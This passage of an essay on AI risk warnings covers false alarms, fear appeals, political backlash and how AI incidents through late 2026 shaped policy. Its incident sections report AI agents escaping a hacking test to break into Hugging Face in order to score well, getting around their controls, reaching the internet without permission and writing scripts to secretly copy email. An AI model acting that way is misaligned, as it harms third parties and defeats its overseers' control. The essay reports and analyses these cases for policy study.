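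0.40 / (0.40 + 0.02) ≈ 95 per cent,

and her estimate of disaster on the next run should rise to about 19 per cent. The participants who felt safer were making the first calculation when they had the information for the second.

A near miss can make people more careful if they notice how close the disaster came. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied decisions about hurricanes and oil rigs. People took more risks after a near miss if they saw it as a disaster that did not happen, but took more precautions if they saw it as one that almost happened.

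The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face fits either description. Nobody died and OpenAI contained its agents, but the agents had attacked another company without anyone asking them to. An AI company has an obvious reason to prefer the first description, and it usually knows more than anyone else about how close an incident came to disaster. Participants in these experiments were mostly individuals judging imaginary situations, so the results cannot predict what a company's safety team will do. But people at NASA misjudged the lucky manager much as the students did, which suggests that technical training is not enough to prevent this mistake.

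### False alarms

About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, so they are a good test of whether false alarms put people in danger. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings not followed by a tornado). Other things being equal, deaths were 12 to 29 per cent higher and injuries 14 to 32 per cent higher where the ratio was one standard deviation higher. They estimate that a fall in the national ratio over the period cut deaths by 4 to 11 per cent.

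Earlier warnings also save lives, and the two effects were about the same size. Simmons and Sutter concluded that forecasters could not reduce casualties either by warning more readily or by waiting until they were more certain.

The earlier research counted casualties but did not ask people why they had or had not taken shelter. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues surveyed people soon after tornado warnings in their counties. Residents of counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter or otherwise protect themselves, which fits the casualty figures. Yet residents had little idea how common false alarms were. On a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (very frequent), 65 per cent chose 1 or 2, although more than half of the warnings in most areas were false. People probably don't lose faith in a warning system because of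 false alarms they haven't noticed, so something else about those counties may explain the result. Trainor and colleagues urged caution in interpreting it.

A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no such effect. Among 4,162 people surveyed in the southeastern United States, a county's false-alarm ratio did not predict whether they took protective action. People who believed false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter. However, the study mostly compared unreliable warnings with very unreliable ones, because the average ratio in these counties was nearly 90 per cent and about 30 per cent of respondents lived where every warning in the previous five years had been false.

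Researchers have cited a University of Washington experiment on both sides of this question. Volunteers in the experiment decided whether to act on winter weather forecasts. PreventionWeb, a website on disaster risk, presents the results as the first evidence that false alarms lead people to ignore weather warnings. Lim and colleagues cite them as evidence against a strong effect, because reducing the number of false alarms did not significantly increase compliance. Both descriptions can be accurate if the effect is real but small. The volunteers also made better decisions when a forecast included a probability, which suggests an easy way for forecasters to protect their credibility.

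These findings about tornado warnings are hard to apply directly to AI. A tornado warning covers one area for less than about an hour, and then everyone can see whether it was right. A warning that AI might kill everyone this century could remain unresolved for decades, and some people will see each quiet year as a failure while others consider it irrelevant. The tornado research does suggest what the public holds against forecasters. More than a third of the people Trainor and colleagues questioned defined a false alarm as a warning given without good reason, and slightly more defined it as a reasonable warning that did not come true. A few thought forecasters lied. If people judge AI warnings the same way, forecasters who give honest reasons and odds should lose less trust when they are wrong.

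### The year 2000

Warnings can also fail to come true because people acted on them. In the 1990s many programs stored years as two digits, so a computer could mistake 2000 for 1900. Governments and companies spent years finding and repairing the faulty code. The US Commerce Department estimated the cost at about $100 billion for the United States alone. When 2000 arrived, very little broke. Programmers took this as proof that the work had succeeded, but many other people concluded that the "Y2K" problem had been a hoax.

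The Australian economist John Quiggin is among those who think much of the Y2K spending was unnecessary. Italy and several other countries prepared much less than the United States or Britain and had few problems. Many small firms and schools that had barely prepared also had few problems. For unimportant systems, it would have been cheaper to wait and fix whatever failed.

Defenders of the programme reply that latecomers benefited from software that suppliers had already repaired for their American customers, and often had fewer old computers to worry about. Some faults also got through. The United States lost part of the intelligence from its spy satellites for a few days. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, so more than 150 received wrong Down's syndrome screening results.

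Probably both sides are partly right. Banks and telephone companies could not safely have waited to see what broke, while plenty of offices paid consultants to check equipment that hardly mattered. Nobody can say exactly how much of the money was wasted, but people can at least compare organisations that repaired their systems with those that did not. Engineers could also test a computer by setting its clock forward. If safeguards prevent an AI disaster, the people who insisted on them will seem to have raised a false alarm unless they have comparable evidence, such as records of attacks that the safeguards blocked or tests of the same model without them.

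### GPT-2

The best-known supposed false alarm in AI came in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any text. Given the opening of a news story about unicorns in the Andes, it wrote several more fairly convincing paragraphs. OpenAI released a much smaller version and held back the full one, saying people might use it to write fake news, impersonate others, or produce spam and phishing messages in bulk. The company called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

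Headlines reduced this to an AI too dangerous to release, and other researchers made fun of it. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked that babies might also grow up to spread fake news and asked whether people should stop having them. More serious critics objected that OpenAI was getting publicity for a claim outsiders could not check. That August, two recent Brown University graduates built a similar model with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

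The full GPT-2 often became incoherent within a page, and anyone can now download far better models. The announcement was probably a false alarm about GPT-2 itself, although nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had released everything in February. It was still fairly accurate about where the technology was going, since spam, fake articles and impersonation made with later language models are now common.

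A fair judgement also depends on how much harm caution does. OpenAI delayed GPT-2, a research model, for nine months, which inconvenienced some academics and hardly anyone else. The delay did more damage to OpenAI's credibility, because people still bring up GPT-2 when a company says a new model is dangerous. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) similarly argues that when AI companies promise to add safeguards at set thresholds, false positives erode credibility and create pressure to relax standards, while false negatives let harm build up unnoticed.

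### Do frightening messages work?

Even an accurate warning could fail if it frightened people into ignoring it. In 1953 the psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach found that people might respond to frightening messages by not paying attention, avoiding the subject, or becoming aggressive towards the messenger. *Appeal to fear in health care* describes this work and notes that researchers have recommended caution ever since.

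Later evidence is more favourable to frightening messages. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and more than 27,000 people. On average, these messages improved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who saw the frightening message scored higher than about 61 per cent of the comparison group. The effect was modest but positive in nearly all circumstances, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found none in which fear backfired.

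Messages worked better when they did the following:

- told people that they could take the recommended action and that it would help
- described the danger as both severe and likely to affect the audience personally
- asked for something people need do only once, such as getting a vaccination, instead of a lasting change like regular exercise.

The studies often compared more frightening messages with less frightening ones, not with messages that used no fear. In Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015), Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, advises campaigners not to rely on fear alone, because teaching people the skills they need usually works better. Changing what people do is also harder than changing what they say. A 2024 review of 54 articles, *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*,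 reports better attitudes and intentions, but only one study had measured behaviour. In that study, adding fear to a flipchart about tetanus did not change how many people got vaccinated.

Unlike effective health warnings, warnings about human extinction from AI often fail to make the danger feel personal or to offer an action that people can expect to help. A smoker can expect to benefit from quitting, but a citizen who fears superintelligence and writes to a legislator, though that is a single, clear action, will probably never know whether the letter mattered. Campaigners can partly fix this by asking people to support a particular bill, but they have more trouble making the danger feel personal.

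In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues say they think campaigners should mostly stop warning of catastrophe. They work for advocacy and communications organisations and want strong AI rules. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about extinction did worst overall.

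This method ranks messages against one another, so some theme had to come last. It cannot show that warnings of extinction reduce concern or make people hostile. Nobody measured whether participants later signed or wrote anything. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents, so a catastrophe may be persuasive when people can picture it.

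Trippenbach and colleagues offer three reasons why warnings of extinction persuade poorly: people underestimate how fast exponential growth is, they engage less with dangers remote from their own lives, and they avoid thinking about death. The third reason draws on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defend their self-esteem and existing beliefs. Tannenbaum and colleagues had tested three predictions from that theory about messages that mention death, and the data supported none of them. The remoteness of the danger seems a better explanation. It could also explain an exception, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that did influence opinion. Trippenbach and colleagues think the film worked because people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many viewers remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. If they are right, warnings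 of an AI catastrophe will persuade more people once something similar has happened, as believers in a warning shot have argued.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics also complain that speculation about extinction draws attention away from the harm AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and fake pornography. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 editorial in which the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and called stories about existential risk fearmongering.

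*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

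The catastrophic headlines made people more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe. The table shows their effect on ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group. The last column gives the probability of a result at least that extreme if the headlines had no effect, adjusted because Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses.

| What people rated about immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
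|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Their impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Their impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Their likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Their likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

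If talk of extinction distracted people, these changes should be mostly negative. Only one is negative, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (0.05) and did not recur in the larger third experiment. People in every group also thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than catastrophic ones. One commentator worried about extinction took the result as a sign that concern about one AI danger tends to go with concern about another (*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*).

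That is good evidence about readers, but the critics also worried about editors, legislators and funders, who have limited pages, hours and money. A minister who cares about both biased software and extinction may still have time for only one bill. The experiments also measured opinions just after people read a few headlines, so they cannot rule out a slower effect over years of coverage.

### Fear as a business strategy

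The most open hostility to warnings has come from people with political power. In October 2025 Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who had been OpenAI's policy director when it held back GPT-2, published an essay saying he was deeply afraid of what AI was becoming. David Sacks, a venture capitalist advising President Trump on AI, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a "frenzy" of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups.

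Regulatory capture here means that a large company supports rules that it can afford and its smaller rivals cannot. The suspicion is reasonable in general, since established firms in many industries have done this. But the California law that Anthropic had just endorsed places its main duties on companies with revenue above $500 million a year, as Amodei pointed out in reply, and few start-ups earn that much. The law makes developers of frontier AI publish their safety plans. Sacks could still answer that one state's law encourages other states to pass their own, and that the next law may not have a similar exemption.

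Others say the warnings are marketing, because a company that calls its product powerful enough to end the world is also telling customers and investors that the product is extremely powerful. In November 2025, LeCun accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to scare people so that governments would regulate openly available models out of existence. Hoes and Gilardi found that frightening headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing catastrophe, which gives some support to the first step of the marketing theory. But this finding doesn't show that the headlines led anyone to buy a subscription.

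The theory also doesn't easily explain warnings from people with nothing to sell. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the danger, Stuart Russell is a professor, and Jacob Coxon had already given up his job at a leading AI company when he posted his warning in September 2026. And a warning can be true even if the person giving it profits from it. A company's financial interest in a warning is a good reason to seek a second opinion, through tests by people the company does not pay.

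By autumn 2026 the charge had spread well beyond Anthropic. Rick Moran, writing for the conservative website PJ Media in October, predicted that the first serious AI incident would bring "hysteria", fed by people who profit politically from it, and could set the technology back a decade. He accepted that caution was necessary and that companies might have to pause some releases. His argument is mainly about who would exploit an incident, and he expects the worst hysteria after a disaster, not after a failed warning.

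Trump has called the fear of extinction a hoax. People close to him told the *New York Times* that he dismissed it because he was concerned that a slowdown in AI could crash the stock market and cause a recession. That would not be a cry-wolf effect, in which people dismiss a warning because earlier predictions didn't come true. More careful wording would do little to change the mind of someone who opposes a warning because acting on it could hurt the economy.

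### Accepting the risk of a false alarm

In September 2026, *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman addressed the charge of crying wolf about AI. He wrote that he would rather be remembered as the boy who cried wolf when no wolf came "than as someone who got eaten by it". He compared AI to the September 11 attacks and COVID-19, which he thought had caught governments off guard through a failure of imagination.

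Friedman is reasoning like the analyst in the Pearl Harbor model, for whom even a small chance of disaster can justify an alert. But in the fable the boy's earlier lies are the reason nobody comes when the wolf does. A fuller rule has to include the damage a false alarm does to later warnings. If *p* is the probability of disaster, *L* the loss a warning would prevent, *c* the cost of an alert and *k* the cost of lost credibility when the alert proves false, then a warning is worthwhile if

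*p* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *k*.

Suppose, as before, that *L* is two hundred times *c*, which put the threshold at 0.5 per cent. Now suppose each false alarm makes people ten percentage points less likely to heed a later, correct warning about an equally large disaster. Then *k* is 20 times *c*, and the threshold rises to

21 / 220 ≈ 9.5 per cent.

If the loss from each false alarm is only one percentage point, the threshold is about 1.5 per cent. The research on tornadoes is too inconsistent to show which figure is closer, even for tornadoes. Someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 10 or 20 per cent should speak up in either case, while someone who puts it at 2 per cent has more reason to hesitate.

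It also helps to ask for precautions worth having anyway. Friedman said he would "stand down" when the United States and China started working together to protect water systems, power grids and the internet. Criminals and hostile governments already attack these, so the work would be useful even if AI never turned out to be a threat. He also asked for more, including a long-term agreement between the two countries on limits for AI systems, and a false alarm would do more harm there.

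Friedman answers the complaint that regulation would cripple the industry by citing Eric Beinhocker, an Oxford economist, who argues that airlines and drug companies grew so large because regulation gave their customers confidence. Friedman expects that after an AI catastrophe the public will be angry with those who opposed rules, not with those who asked for them.

### What the public thinks

In polls, the American public shows little sign of sharing the politicians' hostility. Pew Research Center found in June 2025 that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, up from 37 per cent in 2021. Only one in ten were more excited than concerned. In a Gallup survey that year, 80 per cent, including large majorities in both parties, wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. Earlier surveys reviewed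 in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* also consistently found more concern than excitement, though many people felt both equally.

Politicians also differ in their views on regulating AI. That study surveyed local officials across the United States in 2022 and 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT made AI a national subject. Democrats supported regulation more strongly in both years, but Republican support grew, and most Republican officials were in favor by 2023. Warnings about extinction were spreading over the same period and evidently did not prevent this shift, although ChatGPT itself may have caused it.

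There is little evidence that the public has grown more complacent or more alarmed. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, about 60 per cent of people in various polls have said they are concerned about losing control of AI, and that share has held roughly steady through several years of prominent warnings. Online searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low throughout. Searches for "AI regulation" rose noticeably only in August 2025, after news reports about a teenager who killed himself following long conversations with a chatbot.

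The public is more suspicious of the companies. Trippenbach and colleagues also report a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in the United States and four European countries, in which 42 per cent thought that AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind and 33 per cent thought they did. When the head of an AI company warns of disaster, many listeners probably share the worry but distrust the speaker.

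In the same survey, people ranked AI as less important than war, climate change, unemployment or mental health. So although most voters disagree with a politician who dismisses the warnings, few are likely to vote on the issue.

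## What have AI incidents changed so far?

That survey dates from June 2025. In an exit poll at the American midterm elections of November 2026, 56 per cent of voters considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The figure probably overstates interest in AI's dangers. Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* notes that more voters named corruption, the cost of living, the war with Iran or immigration, and that campaigns against data centres have mostly been about noise, the environment and electricity bills. Still, candidates in both parties campaigned on AI, which few had done before.

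Five AI events since late 2022 provide a rough test of the disaster argument. They can show whether smaller shocks follow the path that Birkland and Kingdon described, from public attention through organised pressure to legislation. None was close to Chernobyl's scale, so the effect of a disaster that large remains untested. In the table, a rule counts as binding only if a government can enforce it.

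| Event | Did attention rise? | Did groups mobilise? | Did lawmakers take it up? | Did a binding rule follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release of ChatGPT and the open letters, 2022–23 | Yes, worldwide | Yes | Yes | In the European Union, yes; in the United States, an executive order that lasted less than fifteen months |
| Deaths of young people linked to chatbots, 2024–25 | Yes | Yes, with parents in the lead | Yes | Yes, in California |
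| Restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Yes, mainly among officials and security specialists | Mainly companies, to repair software | To some extent | Only a brief order about a later model |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | None in the United States by early December |
| Jacob Coxon's resignation, September 2026 | Yes, intensely | Yes | Yes | None in the United States by early December |

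The last column needs the most care, because a rule that follows an event may have been on its way already.

### ChatGPT and the open letters

ChatGPT alarmed many people without doing any harm that the public noticed at the time. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no major lab stopped. Two months later, the labs' own heads signed the short statement about extinction.

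The federal government responded quickly, but the response did not last. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about their largest training runs and the results of safety tests, but President Trump rescinded it soon after returning to office. In 2024, a bipartisan Senate group recommended that the country spend at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and safeguards for it, but there was little follow-up, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Senator John Hickenlooper said in November 2026 that "there's a perception that we haven't done anything," according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

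The shock of ChatGPT had more effect in the European Union. The European Commission had proposed its AI law in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT, without any rules for general-purpose systems. Legislators wrote most of the rules for those systems after ChatGPT appeared, and the rules began to apply in August 2025. So the shock changed the contents of a law that was coming anyway, much as the 1937 poisonings did.

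California state senator Scott Wiener introduced a bill in February 2024 that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophes and keep the ability to shut their systems down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. A year later he signed a milder successor, SB 53, which requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. New York and Illinois have since copied it, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026).

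No AI disaster preceded any of these laws, which counts against the view that governments never act without one. But the state laws mostly require companies to describe their precautions, and someone who wants governments to hold back frontier AI could fairly say that these laws fall far short of doing so.

### Deaths linked to chatbots

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a fourteen-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot made by Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. In January 2025 California state senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243, a bill on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Garcia campaigned for it.

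Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old Californian, died by suicide that April after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in late August, about two weeks before the legislature's final votes. OpenAI has denied that ChatGPT caused his death. Newsom signed the bill on 13 October.

SB 243 requires operators to have a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide, and to remind users they know are children, at least every three hours, that they are talking to a machine. It also gives people harmed by a violation the right to sue. Padilla introduced the bill three months before Raine died, so Raine's death can't have prompted it. Setzer's death is a more likely reason, though the Raine lawsuit probably helped the bill through the last votes.

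More attention did not make the law stricter. Lawmakers dropped a clause against reward techniques that keep users coming back as the bill went through the legislature. Newsom vetoed a tougher bill on the day he signed this one. The vetoed bill would have kept companion chatbots from children unless the operator could show that certain harms were not foreseeable. Companies also made their own changes. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and Character.AI ended open-ended conversations for under-18s in November.

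### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but said it would not release it to the public because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their systems first. OpenAI had also held back GPT-2 in 2019, but outsiders had little way to check the claimed danger. With Mythos Preview, the organisations with access could check by looking for the flaws in their own code.

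Russell told Gilman that in mid-2026 the Commerce Department ordered another Anthropic model off the market for a couple of weeks. The order was the closest thing to a binding rule, and it was the only time in these five cases that an American agency stopped a frontier product.

A bill called the FRONTIER Act would give the commerce secretary a regular power to issue such orders. The secretary could suspend or restrict a company's work on a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for disobedience, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

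### The break-in at Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July 2026, during a test of their hacking abilities, OpenAI's agents left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to get information that would help them do well on the test. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* says OpenAI first detected suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion three days earlier.

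Here the victim spoke first, which is unusual, so OpenAI did not have the head start that Birkland thought companies usually have.

Most later disclosures followed the usual pattern. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had internet access during tests when they should not have. In September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and set out plans for a disclosure framework (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*). In October it disclosed another four, involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of these critical but, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, did not discover or disclose them until months afterwards. On 18 November it described an agent that had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email but had never run them.

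Manifold Security, a company that sells protection against AI agent incidents, has counted 59 public cases between July 2025 and September 2026. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median time from an agent's first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days, and that companies fully explained the root cause in 24 per cent of cases. By then, a company has usually fixed the fault and can announce the problem and the repair together, which may be responsible but makes the incident a weak focusing event.

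The number of cases may also be rising. Britain's Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which tracks reported loss-of-control incidents, counted 11.3 a day in the thirty days to 7 August, compared with an earlier peak of 10.5 in March. Some of that rise may come from increased reporting, since a famous break-in gives people a reason to report things they would have ignored in the spring.

### What was already moving

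Several measures that people might credit to the break-in or to Coxon's resignation on 8 September were already under way before one or both events. All dates in the table are from 2026.

| Measure | Timing | Effect of the break-in or resignation |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois's SB 315 | The governor signed it on 6 July | None; the break-in began five days later |
| AI laws signed in California in September | The legislature had to finish voting by 31 August | The break-in could have prompted late amendments; the resignation came too late to change the text |
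| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in June or July | Probably not the reason for the original bill |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced on 23 July | The break-in may have prompted it |
| Bill to ban superintelligence | Sponsors announced it on 3 September | The break-in may have contributed; the resignation came five days later |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Sponsors announced it on 9 September | Sponsors cited the break-in |

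California's legislature stops accepting most new bills in February, so a bill that Newsom signed in September had either existed for months or begun as an older bill whose text legislators replaced. Replacing a bill's text in August is legal and fairly common, so the July break-in, in which agents attacked a company, could have influenced what these laws contain. But California did not simply write the whole set in response to it.

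Sources disagree on when the FRONTIER Act's Republican author, Jay Obernolte, introduced it. Crowell & Moring say June, and WLRN says July. Even a July introduction would have left little time after the break-in became public to negotiate a bill on audits, licensing and emergency powers with Democratic co-sponsors.

The clearest legislative effects are narrower. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidance on how organisations should track and control AI agents. Two other proposals, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, would let people sue the operators and developers of agents that carry out hacks.

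These bills treat the break-in as different kinds of problem. The FrameWorks Institute studies how people talk about public issues. Its opinion piece in The Contrarian, *Better AI Starts With Better Framing of AI*, criticizes politicians for talking about the agents as if they were characters in a *Terminator* film. That encourages people to think about catching and punishing agents rather than regulating the companies that make them. The same criticism could be made of guidance on tracking agents, but not of a right to sue developers.

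### What followed directly

Companies reacted faster than legislators, and usually said why. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until the 28th. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused some riskier training for several weeks. In September, after another agent got around its controls, OpenAI announced a broader pause on work with its most capable models. The *Wall Street Journal* then reported that OpenAI had shelved a model due for release in October.

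These pauses cost the companies time and money, so they were more than gestures. They also ended, or will end, when the companies decide.

On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower development of AI capability. *The people building the most powerful AI* (Carson, 2026) says that he cited the Hugging Face break-in as one reason, which is direct evidence that the incident influenced his call. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk agreed with the call, and AI-related shares fell around the world the following Monday.

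One practical result was that Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. Anthropic has said it will admit six staff from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. But at least some of this access was not a result of the call in Amodei's essay. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), METR published a report on 5 November that four of its researchers had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic preparing. They must have started by about 20 August, more than three weeks before the essay.

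The government's part is harder to assign to any one event:

- On 29 September the heads of six companies signed an accord with President Trump. Its main measures are internal and external safety audits, all voluntary, though it leaves room for later regulation.
- The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed at the end of September that it was investigating the leading AI companies. According to Axios, the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in.
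- On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a regular dialogue. The talks were already on the calendar when Coxon resigned.
- Norway and Finland announced a declaration in September calling for mandatory tests before release, with a legal bar on models that fail. It has no legal force itself.

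The channel with China is as modest as the post-Chernobyl convention on reporting nuclear accidents, but it could be useful. If an AI system attacked a Chinese network without orders from anyone in America, both governments would want a quick way to communicate that.

### Three weeks in September

Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months, giving up his shares, and posted that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several current employees publicly agreed. Although Coxon harmed nobody and revealed no new incident, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for action within days (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*).

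The resignation caused much more commotion in Congress than the break-in. One reason may be that most politicians had never heard from an AI researcher before, according to Sam Silverman, a policy adviser quoted in Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. The two events also seem to have reinforced each other. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote to OpenAI about the break-in in the week of Coxon's post, some eight weeks after Hugging Face had made it public. Detailed reports had come out in late August, which may also explain the timing. Kingdon found that a crisis does more when it confirms an existing worry, and Coxon's warning reached people who had just read about agents attacking a company.

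OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, even used Kingdon's vocabulary: "The AI policy window is open, for now. We intend to use it."

Senate negotiators were discussing a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that a company was taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test its products. Part of the measure would also have blocked states from enforcing some of their own AI laws (Reuters, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on a separate bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026).

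Trump said that existing powers were enough. On 16 September, eight days after Coxon's post, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the window for action before the midterms as "essentially shut". *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that by the 29th the main negotiators, Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, had both said their talks had stalled.

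Three weeks is very fast even for Downs's cycle, but the cause was probably the situation in Congress rather than boredom. When Coxon posted, the House had only a few working days left before the election, its Republican leaders showed no hurry, and the negotiators had not agreed on a bill. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," Senator Mark Warner told the Associated Press. Congress had arguably just had one, but it lacked a text that both sides would sign. Under Kingdon's theory, the first thing to check is whether such a text exists.

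Some listeners also doubted Coxon himself. Cruz and David Sacks shared posts with questions about whether he had coordinated with campaign groups, and Coxon replied that the decision was his own. A senior Democrat, speaking anonymously, told Solender that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their credibility. The Democrat still supported a special committee on AI.

### Victims and near misses

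Victims appear to have moved lawmakers more than near misses did, though politics may also explain the difference. California's Democratic legislature passed SB 243 within a year of Garcia's lawsuit, while a Republican Congress with a hostile president had passed nothing nearly five months after the Hugging Face break-in. Psychologists have long known that people give more to help one named person than to help many anonymous ones, but the effect is small on average.

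Comparing responses from the same legislature is fairer. In one autumn, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, which concerns catastrophes that have not happened, and two weeks later SB 243, which concerns harm with named victims. Congress passed neither kind of law. A bipartisan bill on children's online safety has repeatedly stalled there, although bereaved parents have campaigned for it for years.

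Two legislatures are a small sample, but they suggest that who holds power matters more than whether anyone has died. Luca and colleagues found the same about gun laws after mass shootings.

Victims do seem to affect what a law covers. SB 243 deals with suicide, children and chatbots passing as human because those were the facts of the cases. It would do nothing about an AI agent that breaks into another company's systems. If deaths linked to chatbots remain the best-known harm from AI, we should expect more laws about chatbots. Those could be good laws without making a loss of control less likely.

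The same thing happened with data centres. In the midterms, voters in ten states decided local questions about them. In 44 of the 45 questions with complete counts, they backed restrictions or rejected new developments. The Center for AI Safety doubts that this will reduce catastrophic risk, since companies can build elsewhere and improve models in other ways. People most readily turned their unease about AI into binding rules where the harm was local and they could vote on it directly.

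Financial losses alone might qualify an AI incident as a disaster. Under a draft federal bill that Anthropic has circulated, the government could ask a judge to block a model if officials could foresee that it might soon kill or badly hurt more than fifty people, or cause losses above $1 billion. No incident that AI companies have disclosed has caused damage above $1 billion or widespread deaths, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

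### After the election

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They take over in January 2027. Their leading proposals include federal safety standards, continuous outside evaluation of frontier models, compulsory incident reports and a requirement that companies be able to shut their systems down.

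The party has not agreed on which of these to pass, or whether federal rules should override state ones. Incoming committee heads have lobbied against a special House committee on AI because it would take work away from theirs. Lori Trahan, a Democratic co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, is rewriting it to add disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors, and she may go ahead without Obernolte. That would make the bill stronger but less likely to pass.

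By then, newspapers were covering another story. On 29 October the *New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials had concluded that a woman close to Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, was a Chinese intelligence asset. METR's November report also competed for attention with the election. In it, METR estimated, very roughly, that AI development at Anthropic was going twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI models. Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders could not judge how convincing it was.

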